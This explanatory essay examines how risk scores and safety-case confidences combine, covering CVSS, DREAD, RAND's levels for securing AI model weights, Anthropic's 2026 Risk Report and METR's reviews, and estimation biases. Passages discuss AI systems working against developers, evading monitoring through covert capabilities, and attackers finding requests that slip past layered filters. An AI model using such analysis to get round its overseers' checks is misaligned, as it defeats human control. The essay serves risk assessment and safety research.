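The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists their values as 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other four factors reflect where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part.

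The inputs to the impact and exploitability formulas are not probabilities, although the impact formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, and the exploitability formula looks like the product rule for four conditions. A total loss of confidentiality gets 0.56 rather than 1, and the four factors for the easiest possible attack multiply to only 0.47.

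| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of all three, easiest attack | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| Total loss of all three, hardest attack | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| Low loss of confidentiality only, easiest attack | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 |

The hardest attack requires physical access, preparation, administrator privileges and a user's help. Its exploitability is about 1/32 of the easiest attack's, but the score falls only from 9.8 to 6.0 because the formula adds impact to exploitability. If exploitability measured the chance of an attack and impact measured the damage, multiplying them would give the expected damage, which would fall by a factor of about 32.

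The CVSS base score formula comes from curve fitting. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that members of the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity. Hired mathematicians then looked for an equation to reproduce those judgments, but could not match them all. The official specification does not explain the constants, or why the version for flaws with wider effects contains a term raised to the fifteenth power.

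Mell and colleagues tested the result by asking twelve experts from the same group to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90 per cent of the flaws in the national database. The CVSS scores differed from the closest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgments by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions, but the comparison does not test whether attackers exploit high-scoring flaws more often or do more harm with them.

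CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023 according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, replaced the equation with a ranking. FIRST, which owns CVSS, describes the procedure in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The CVSS developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups in pairs. They used the Elo method, which ranks chess players from their game results, to turn the comparisons into one order. Five members of the maintaining group then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical severity, and the developers averaged their choices.

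*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains how an analyst scores a new flaw. The analyst converts eleven ratings into six levels and looks up that combination of levels in a table of 270 scores. Each score is for the most severe flaw with that combination, so the analyst subtracts a correction for a milder one.

A ranking is easier to defend than a product of numbers with no probability meaning, because it means only that experts consider one flaw worse than another. The final scores still look like measurements, but the procedure doesn't establish that a flaw scoring 9 is one and a half times as bad as one scoring 6. CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem in its own version with decision tables that produce only a label, such as "high". FIRST also warns that the basic score measures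 severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

### Averages and products of ratings

DREAD, a scheme that originated at Microsoft, scores a threat by averaging its ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often on a scale from 0 to 10. A threat rated 0 for exploitability and 10 for everything else averages 8, although nobody can carry it out. A threat rated 8 for everything has the same average and is plainly worse.

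Averaging the strength of defences can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a company rates its protection at 9 out of 10 in eight areas and 1 out of 10 in a ninth. The average is 8.1, but an attacker who can find the weak area faces a defence rated 1. The average is a suitable measure only if the attacker strikes at random and the ratings are proportional to the chance of stopping an attack.

Multiplying the ratings would catch the zero for exploitability, but would introduce a different error. Many organisations rate the likelihood and damage of a threat on scales from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A threat with likelihood 4 and damage 2 gets the same score of 8 as one with likelihood 2 and damage 4. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a 1 per cent chance per year and a likelihood of 4 means 50 per cent, while a damage rating of 2 means $10,000 and a rating of 4 means $10 million. The expected loss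 is $5,000 a year from the first threat and $100,000 from the second.

Like NASA's severity categories, these scales give only an order, so replacing their numbers with others in the same order could reverse the ranking of two products. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the ratings would be exponents, and the analyst should add them to multiply the underlying quantities. A threat rated 3 and 3 would then have the same expected loss as one rated 5 and 1, because both sums are 6, even though the products are 9 and 5.

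### RAND's security levels

The minimum rule fits some security frameworks much better than an average would. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) considers how to stop thieves from copying the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers learned in training that determine what it can do. The report lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, including stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attacks a system can probably stop, from amateur attempts at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

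Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND explains that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, so better protection against hacking does not make up for poor protection against bribery or physical intrusion. If a company protects its main servers well but keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, a thief can take that copy. A company with level 4 protection in eight categories and level 2 in the ninth therefore has level 2 security against anyone able to exploit the gap. RAND offers its lists of measures as a guide rather than a strict standard, so a company could reach the same security with somewhat different measures.

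To decide which attacks each level should cover, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers have a rating above 1. This cut-off uses only the order of the ratings, but the ratings are rough averages of expert opinion. If nine experts answered 1 and one answered 5, a plain average would be 1.4, which rounds to 1, and the one expert's warning would be lost. RAND did not calculate strict averages, and it disregarded ratings that contradicted known attacks. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

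Cost is also a poor guide to what such attackers can do. RAND points out that a state may spend heavily to develop a method and then use it many times, so each further attack costs little. An attack tree that included the full development cost in every attack would make these attacks look more expensive than they are.

RAND relies on redundancy along each path to the weights, calling for two independent security layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Two such layers can still fail together if they contain the same undiscovered flaw.

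A shared cause of failure limits the benefit of extra layers, as it does with extra pumps. Suppose each layer fails independently against one attack in ten, but one attack in a thousand defeats every layer at once, perhaps because a trusted insider helps. Going from four layers to eight then lowers the chance of a breach only from about 0.0011 to 0.001. Without the shared cause, the chance would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00000001.

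RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, with 44 methods of attack and five cumulative levels. Someone can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, so the weakest path may not involve a computer.

### Correlations that an adversary creates

The most serious objection to calculations about layered safeguards is that an intelligent adversary can make the safeguards fail together even if they never have before. Suppose two filters each let through one harmful request in a hundred, and their failures are independent. One harmful request in 10,000 then gets past both. An attacker who can keep sending requests will need about 10,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it. Records of ordinary use would show no correlation between the filters' failures, although both filters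 fail every time on that request.

The objection is especially strong for a capable AI system that works against its developers, because the system might deliberately create the conditions that Dung and Mai list.

But an attacker may not know every defence and may be unable to probe them without raising an alarm. If each failed request has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack, the chance of finding a request that passes both filters before being caught is about 0.0001/0.0101, or 1 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, it is about 0.1 per cent. Layers therefore give more protection when failed attacks can be detected, however correlated the layers' failures were in the past. Developers can also limit the time and computing power that an AI system has to search for such a request.

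The reply is weaker if the attacker can practise in private. Someone who has stolen the filters, or can build close copies, can search without risking exposure. RAND also reports that most groups capable of sustained, advanced attacks operate for years before anyone discovers them, and that officials never disclose most of the top state attacks they know about. Public records therefore understate the number of attacks and the skill behind them.

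RAND does use some secrecy. At level 3 it suggests placing decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when opened, and hiding their locations from most employees, though many of its experts doubted that decoys work. For testing, it assumes a much better-informed attacker. The outside specialists who try to break in receive the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. They test each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND counts the whole system's security as failed.

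## How should doubts about the parts of a safety case add up?

Under RAND's pass-or-fail rule, testers don't have to estimate how likely each layer is to hold. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model rarely gets such a clear result. The evidence for each part of a safety case leaves some doubt, and the developer has to work out what those doubts imply for the whole case.

### From evidence to a top claim

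A safety case is a tree of claims. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a scheme in which a top claim rests on subclaims, and each subclaim rests on further subclaims or directly on evidence. In one of its examples, a software test process is sound if the test oracle (the means of judging whether each result is correct) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the same software that people will use.

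These three subclaims support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, because something else could have gone wrong with the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a "side claim" that there are no other threats to the test process. The step is then deductive, meaning the conclusion must be true if all the claims beneath it are. They want every step in a finished case to be deductive, because a non-deductive step can leave a doubt unrecorded.

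Reviewers also search for defeaters, objections that would undermine some part of the argument. Until someone refutes a defeater or consciously accepts it as a residual doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. This check works like the minimum rule with only two values. Only if the case passes do reviewers then use probabilities.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine doubts about the parts of a safety case. The first multiplies the confidences in the subclaims and the side claim. If these claims are independent, the product is exactly the probability that all of them are true. The second adds the doubts and treats the total as an upper bound on doubt in the conclusion. If the three subclaims about testing and the side claim each have a confidence of 0.95, the product is 0.81. The doubts add up to 0.2, so confidence in the conclusion is at least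 0.8.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend summing the doubts for steps that are not deductive. This is safe only if the sum includes the doubt about the step itself. Suppose the engineers are certain of all three subclaims but think there is a 0.1 chance that some other flaw spoiled the tests. The doubts about the subclaims add up to 0, but the doubt about the conclusion should be 0.1.

### A case about cyber misuse

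Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on part of a published template for an AI safety case. The top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies partly on a quick response. It claims that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

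- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side claim about that evidence. A fourth side claim connects the three subclaims to the seven-day conclusion, so the argument needs seven confidence values. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues set the confidence that the evidence gives to the three subclaims at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.432, and including the confidence in the four side claims lowers the product to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to more than 1, so the sum method gives a negative confidence, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0.

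The figures of 0.2 and 0 are consistent, because 0.2 is the value for independent claims and 0 is a lower limit that holds however the claims are related. With these inputs, the probability that all seven components hold could be as high as 0.6 if the weakest subclaim failed whenever any other component did, and if no side claim scored below 0.6.

Even that is not quite the probability that the developer meets the deadline. If monitoring took two days and the update took four, the model could still be offline on the seventh day, although the first subclaim was false. A deductive argument shows only that the subclaims are sufficient, whereas Barrett and colleagues treat them as necessary too. A score of 0.2 therefore means that the argument gives little assurance, not that the developer has an 80 per cent chance of missing the deadline.

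They then ask how much confidence each component needs for an overall confidence of 95 per cent. If all seven are equal, the sum method requires 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29 per cent, in each. The product method requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27 per cent. The methods nearly agree because two small doubts seldom both turn out to be justified. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93 per cent in each.

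Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 per cent confidence in claims about future attackers and emergency procedures. An assessor who was justified in that confidence would still be wrong about one such claim in 140, so checking it would take a record of several hundred settled claims. To make such estimates more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues use language models as the panel in a Delphi exercise, in which experts normally make and revise estimates in rounds. Even if this works, models that share errors can agree on a wrong number.

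### What the sum of doubts assumes

By Boole's inequality, the sum of the doubts is an upper limit on the chance that at least one claim is false, however the claims depend on each other. As with the flood walls, the sum is exact only if no two of the claims are ever false together, which is a strong form of dependence. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the sum is exact for independent doubts, and when they list independence among the method's assumptions.

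The mistake matters because the three subclaims about the seven-day deadline are not independent, as Barrett and colleagues point out. They may all depend on the same team, budget and research. A reader who believed that both methods needed independence might discard both results, even though only the product is unjustified.

The product can be too low or too high, depending on what the claims share. Suppose the team is equally likely to be strong or weak. The subclaims have probabilities 0.8, 1 and 0.95 with a strong team, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.65 with a weak one. The averages are still 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and their product is 0.432. But the probability that all three hold is (0.76 + 0.208)/2, or 0.484, so the product is too low.

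A fixed budget could have the opposite effect, since money spent on monitoring can't be spent on emergency procedures. If the developer favours monitoring, the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.65; if it favours emergency procedures, they might be 0.4, 1 and 0.95. The averages are the same again, but the probability that all three subclaims hold is now 0.398. If we don't know how the subclaims depend on each other, that probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

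### Why a more detailed case scores lower

Both methods tend to give a lower overall confidence when a claim is split into more parts. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that staff would take a model offline within a day. A reviewer asks for the reasons, and the developer splits the claim into three: someone with the authority to act is on call, that person is willing to act, and the shutdown procedure works. If the developer gives each part a confidence of 0.95, the product is 0.857, and at 0.9 each it is 0.729. The developer would have to give each part about 0.966 to get back to 0.9.

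The lower figure may be more accurate. Perhaps the developer never considered that the person on call might hesitate to shut down a profitable service, and 0.9 was too high. But the assessors may instead have given each part a familiar round number without checking what the three numbers imply together, which is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy. The arithmetic is the same either way, so we can only decide which figure to believe by examining the reasons behind the numbers.

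For rough calculations, Bloomfield and Rushby propose 95 per cent for a claim with "high" confidence, and elsewhere they suggest that a product of 15 to 25 highs might count as "medium". If the claims are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true falls to 0.46 for fifteen claims and 0.28 for twenty-five.

A regulator who demanded 95 per cent confidence would therefore reward vague cases. Deleting a side claim raises the score, because the calculation treats anything missing as certain. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate with an adjustment factor that raises the result, on the grounds that a case built from many small, well-justified steps deserves more confidence than the product of the confidences in those steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases hard to compare. A simpler safeguard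 would be to record confidence in a claim before splitting it, then investigate any difference from the calculated figure.

### Several arguments for one claim

So far every claim has been needed. A developer can also offer two separate arguments for the same claim, such as a test campaign and a mathematical verification of the code. Engineers call these the legs of a multi-legged argument, and the claim is secure if either leg is sound.

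If each leg has a 0.1 chance of being unsound and the two are independent, both are unsound with probability 0.01. But test engineers and verifiers usually work from the same specification. Suppose the specification has a 0.02 chance of being wrong, which would make both legs unsound, and each leg has enough other, independent weaknesses to bring its total chance of being unsound to 0.1. Both are then unsound with probability 0.027.

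An assessor who has a confidence in the claim, rather than in each leg, needs to know how much of that confidence came from the evidence. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the next table, each leg alone gives a confidence of 0.9 in the claim, and the legs are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

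| Confidence before any evidence | Ratio that raises it to 0.9 | Confidence after both legs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.988 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.9986 |

In the first row, the evidence is worthless. The assessor already believed the claim, and a second worthless leg changes nothing. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and the probability if it is false, and divides their difference by their sum. It is 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way. For example, an oracle's good record on an earlier version of the software is no evidence of how it handles requirements that have since changed.

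Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007) gives a probabilistic model of a two-legged argument about an idealised safety system, with one leg based on testing and the other on verification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt left by the first to a third of its size. Multiplying two small doubts would suggest a far larger reduction. Littlewood and Wright also found that adding an entirely supportive second leg could sometimes leave less confidence than the first leg alone.

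A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and two tests apply the same pass criteria. There is a 10 per cent chance that the criteria are so lenient that everything passes. If they are strict, a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one never passes. Passing one test raises confidence in the system's safety from 80 to 97.3 per cent, but passing both raises it only to 97.1 per cent. An unsafe system can pass the first test only if the criteria are lenient, so it is then certain to pass the second. A safe system that passes the first might still fail the second if the criteria are strict. The second pass therefore makes lenient criteria more likely and slightly lowers confidence that the system is safe.

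Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. It should be rare when the second leg uses different criteria and different people. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest giving extra credit for two bodies of evidence only if they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

### Bayesian networks and their critics

The examples of the strong and weak team and the lenient criteria are small Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the claims that depend on it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each claim. Unlike the product or the sum, it can represent shared causes, several legs, and subclaims that matter to different degrees.

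The conditional probability tables in a network can be large. A claim that depends on seven others, each true or false, needs 128 probabilities, one for each combination. Analysts can reduce this to about one number per component with a "noisy AND", which assumes a standard pattern, but they must then defend that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is seldom credible that experts can supply the full set of conditional probabilities. They see more value in using a network to try out different numbers and find which ones affect the result.

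Dempster–Shafer theory, another alternative, separates disbelief from ignorance. An assessor who knows nothing about a new monitoring system can assign no belief to the claim that it works and none to the claim that it fails. If the monitor is known to catch half of attacks, the assessor can assign 0.5 to the claim that it will catch the next one and 0.5 to the claim that it will miss. An assessor using a single probability might give 0.5 in both cases.

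Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway altered the proposals' own worked examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

The finding is damaging because a confidence figure is most useful when something is wrong with the case. If nine subclaims have a confidence of 0.99 and a tenth has 0, a method that averages them still gives 0.89, whereas multiplying them gives 0 and reveals the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they check the logic first, so a case with an unsupported claim never receives a number, and that they would use a Bayesian network only within single steps. This answers the objection about missing evidence,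 but it doesn't show that a figure of 0.95 for a supported claim is right.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since moved away from one rule for every step, and their 2025 method uses different calculations depending on how independent and how diverse the subclaims are. This seems the right direction, although someone still has to judge how independent they are. Practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) report barriers to assessing confidence, including a lack of guidance and a regress in which an analyst who has calculated a confidence may wonder how confident to be in the calculation.

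### As strong as the weakest premise

A much older view involves no adding or multiplying. Theophrastus, who succeeded Aristotle as head of his school, held that a conclusion takes the character of the weaker premise. If one premise is necessarily true and the other merely happens to be true, the conclusion merely happens to be true. Later philosophers applied this idea to degrees of support, which gives the minimum rule.

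The American philosopher John Pollock defended taking the minimum for what he called degrees of justification. He argued that if every uncertain premise lowered the result, people could not justify a conclusion by a long deduction from premises that are each justified. Yet mathematicians and engineers do this all the time. The rule also removes the penalty for detail, since splitting a premise into three equally well-supported parts does not change the minimum.

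L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, drew a similar rule from court practice. A claimant in a civil case may have to prove two separate points, each on the balance of probabilities. If the points are independent and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent, so the claimant should apparently lose. Courts do not reason this way. Cohen concluded that legal proof uses a different kind of probability, which grades a claim by how many relevant tests it has passed and gives a conjunction the grade of its lowest-graded member. Some safety practitioners similarly assess confidence by counting elements of the argument, such as defeaters.

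Many premises with a probability of 0.99 provide a simple test.

| Number of premises at 0.99 | Minimum | Product | Sum of doubts (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0 |

Suppose 100 inspectors each certify a different part of a system, and each is right 99 times in 100. On average, one certificate per system will be wrong. If the errors are independent, nearly two systems in three will have at least one wrong certificate, so the minimum, 0.99, is far too high as a confidence in the whole set. The minimum would be right if all 100 certificates relied on one measuring instrument that was itself right 99 times in 100, and on nothing else that could go wrong.

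A lottery is an even worse case for the minimum rule. With 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. It is impossible for all of them to lose, but the rule gives that conclusion 0.99. Pollock answered that the premises contradict the known fact that some ticket wins, so they defeat one another and none of them is justified. But this only handles cases where the premises contradict what is known. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the organisers sold no winning ticket, there is no contradiction, and "all the tickets lose" is still almost certainly false.

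Pollock and Cohen could reply that their degrees were never meant to be probabilities. That is fair, but it limits what the rule can do. A reviewer can use a grade to see how well the developer has tested the least-tested premise. Someone deciding whether to accept a risk of catastrophe needs to know how often such arguments turn out to be wrong, which depends partly on the number of premises. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon, but their product is lower than its weakest factor unless every other claim is certain.

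### A conclusion that rests on limited capability

The AI company Anthropic mixes these structures in arguing that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models is unlikely. The argument is part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. The argument separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind by whether it would affect all of a model's behaviour or only certain contexts. The expected harm is a sum over these kinds. Each term is roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely that harm is to escape correction.

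Eight claims, with verbal grades such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", support low values for most of these factors. The claims are far from independent. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the checks Anthropic relies on. Several later claims use the absence of observed misconduct as evidence, which is weak evidence if a model can misbehave unseen. If the first claim is false, it becomes more likely both that there is unknown misalignment and that harm goes uncorrected, so multiplying separate estimates would understate the risk.

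METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

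Under the weakest-premise view, reviewers who find important premises inadequate should reject the conclusion, so it would be puzzling for them to accept it. Accepting it makes sense if the case has several legs, one for each thing a catastrophe requires: a model that would cause one, the ability to do so, and safeguards that fail. A strong reason to doubt the ability is enough to judge the risk low, even if the other two legs are poor.

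The same thing makes the conclusion fragile. Suppose the three conditions have invented probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, each conditional on the ones before it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.001. If a later model raises the second probability to 0.5, the chance rises to 0.05. A more capable model would probably also evade monitoring better, and if that raises the third probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.09, ninety times the original.

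METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities, along with experience of previous models, in agreeing that the sabotage risk from older Claude models was low. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low, but its evidence of limited capability was thin, relying mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could do the work of Anthropic's researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim.

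A safety case that depends on limited capability needs a way to detect when the limit no longer holds. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

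## What errors enter when people estimate the parts?

People estimate most of the numbers in a decomposition. Power plants keep records of pump failures, but nobody has a long record of how often developers take a dangerous AI model offline within a day, so someone has to estimate it. Even the right rule for combining estimates gives a wrong answer if the estimates are wrong. Psychologists have found that these errors follow patterns that depend on how the analyst splits the question.

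### Judging several events at once

A player is offered three bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. In the first, half the marbles are red and the player must draw red in a single draw, so the chance of winning is 0.5. In the second, nine in ten are red and the player must draw red seven times in a row, so the chance is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. In the third, one in ten is red and the player must draw red at least once in seven draws, so the chance is 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

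Most people preferred the second bet to the first, and the first to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. The bets come from Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), and Tversky and Kahneman describe them in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are biased towards the probability of its components, so they overestimate conjunctions (AND) and underestimate disjunctions (OR). Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little.

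Choices between such similar bets show the direction of the error but not its size, because a tiny misjudgment could reverse the order. Later experiments asked for numerical estimates. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013, *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*) gave people more experience of the separate events, people's estimates of the conjunctions tracked the true values more closely but were still too high. Beyth-Marom (1981, *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions. One correction factor is therefore unlikely to work in every case.

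Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone. They ruled out the explanation that people read "or" as "one but not both". The answers looked more like averages of the two probabilities. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.2, the average is 0.4, but "A or B" must have a probability of at least 0.6. An answer of 0.4 lies outside the Fréchet limits, so no dependence between the events could make it right.

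People who judge a whole system by intuition are therefore likely to overestimate the chance that a long list of requirements will all be met, and to underestimate the chance that a machine with many ways to fail will fail. This is a good reason to estimate the parts and calculate the probability for the whole system from them, provided the estimates are sound and the list of parts is complete.

### Causes missing from the tree

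In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Some students saw six branches plus "all other problems". Others saw one of two versions with three of the branches missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers, shown here as percentages.

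| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

The share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent in the first pruned tree and 61.1 per cent in the second, to cover the missing branches. Students who saw the first pruned tree moved only about 6 of the missing branches' 39 percentage points to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. That result matters more for risk assessment because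 it concerns the overall likelihood of failure rather than each cause's share.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. "All other problems" rose from 6 per cent with the full tree to 21.5 per cent with the first pruned tree, when it should have reached 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but in their figures the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into this category and the students only 16 per cent. The groups had 13 and 16 members, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

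*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern: people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations and identified biased availability, the tendency to judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguous categories also contributed. For example, a loose cable could count as a battery fault or a starting fault. A student who puts it under "battery" when the starting branch is missing has not made a mistake, so some of the apparent error may be reasonable reclassification.

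Engineers can miss branches too. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. A fault tree that included the five systems but left out fire would have made their joint failure look almost impossible. NRC guidance calls such gaps "completeness uncertainty". The guidance lets a plant's operator use a cautious calculation to check whether missing items matter to a decision, but only after someone has noticed that they are missing.

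### Causes spelled out one by one

Describing an event in more detail can also make people judge it more likely. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions rather than to events. "Death due to an accident" describes the same event as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description more likely.

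In the theory, each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, as against an alternative B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause" has 8, so the judged probability of an accident is 0.2. If listing the kinds of accident raises their support to 3, the probability becomes 3/11, or 0.27. If the list covers the other causes instead and raises their support to 12, the probability falls to 2/14, or 0.14.

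In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 doctors at Stanford. Each doctor read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis and two more diagnoses on their list. "None of the above" received 50 per cent on the short list, but the same possibilities received 69 per cent in total on the long list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 per cent. The effect appeared even though all the doctors knew that their answers had to add up to 100 per cent.

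In another test, each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv judged one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The four averages total 164 per cent, and each was above the published frequency. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students only two possibilities, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, the averages were 21 and 78 per cent, which total 99. The theory predicts a total near 100 in this case because each description is the other's alternative.

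The wording also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether a patient with a fever and a headache needed a brain scan. The share who recommended the scan was 20 per cent when the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32 per cent when it also listed four more serious possibilities.

Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 percent, even though chance had picked the question each person answered. This suggests that people don't overestimate only because they take a question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome is likely.

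The two-possibility rule has exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100 per cent. In an earlier experiment, some people judged how likely alcohol was to freeze at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged how likely the reverse was. Their average answers added up to less than 100 per cent, perhaps because people who know little about either claim find neither convincing. If an analyst asks one group how likely an obscure hazard is to happen and another how likely it is not to, both groups could therefore give low probabilities.

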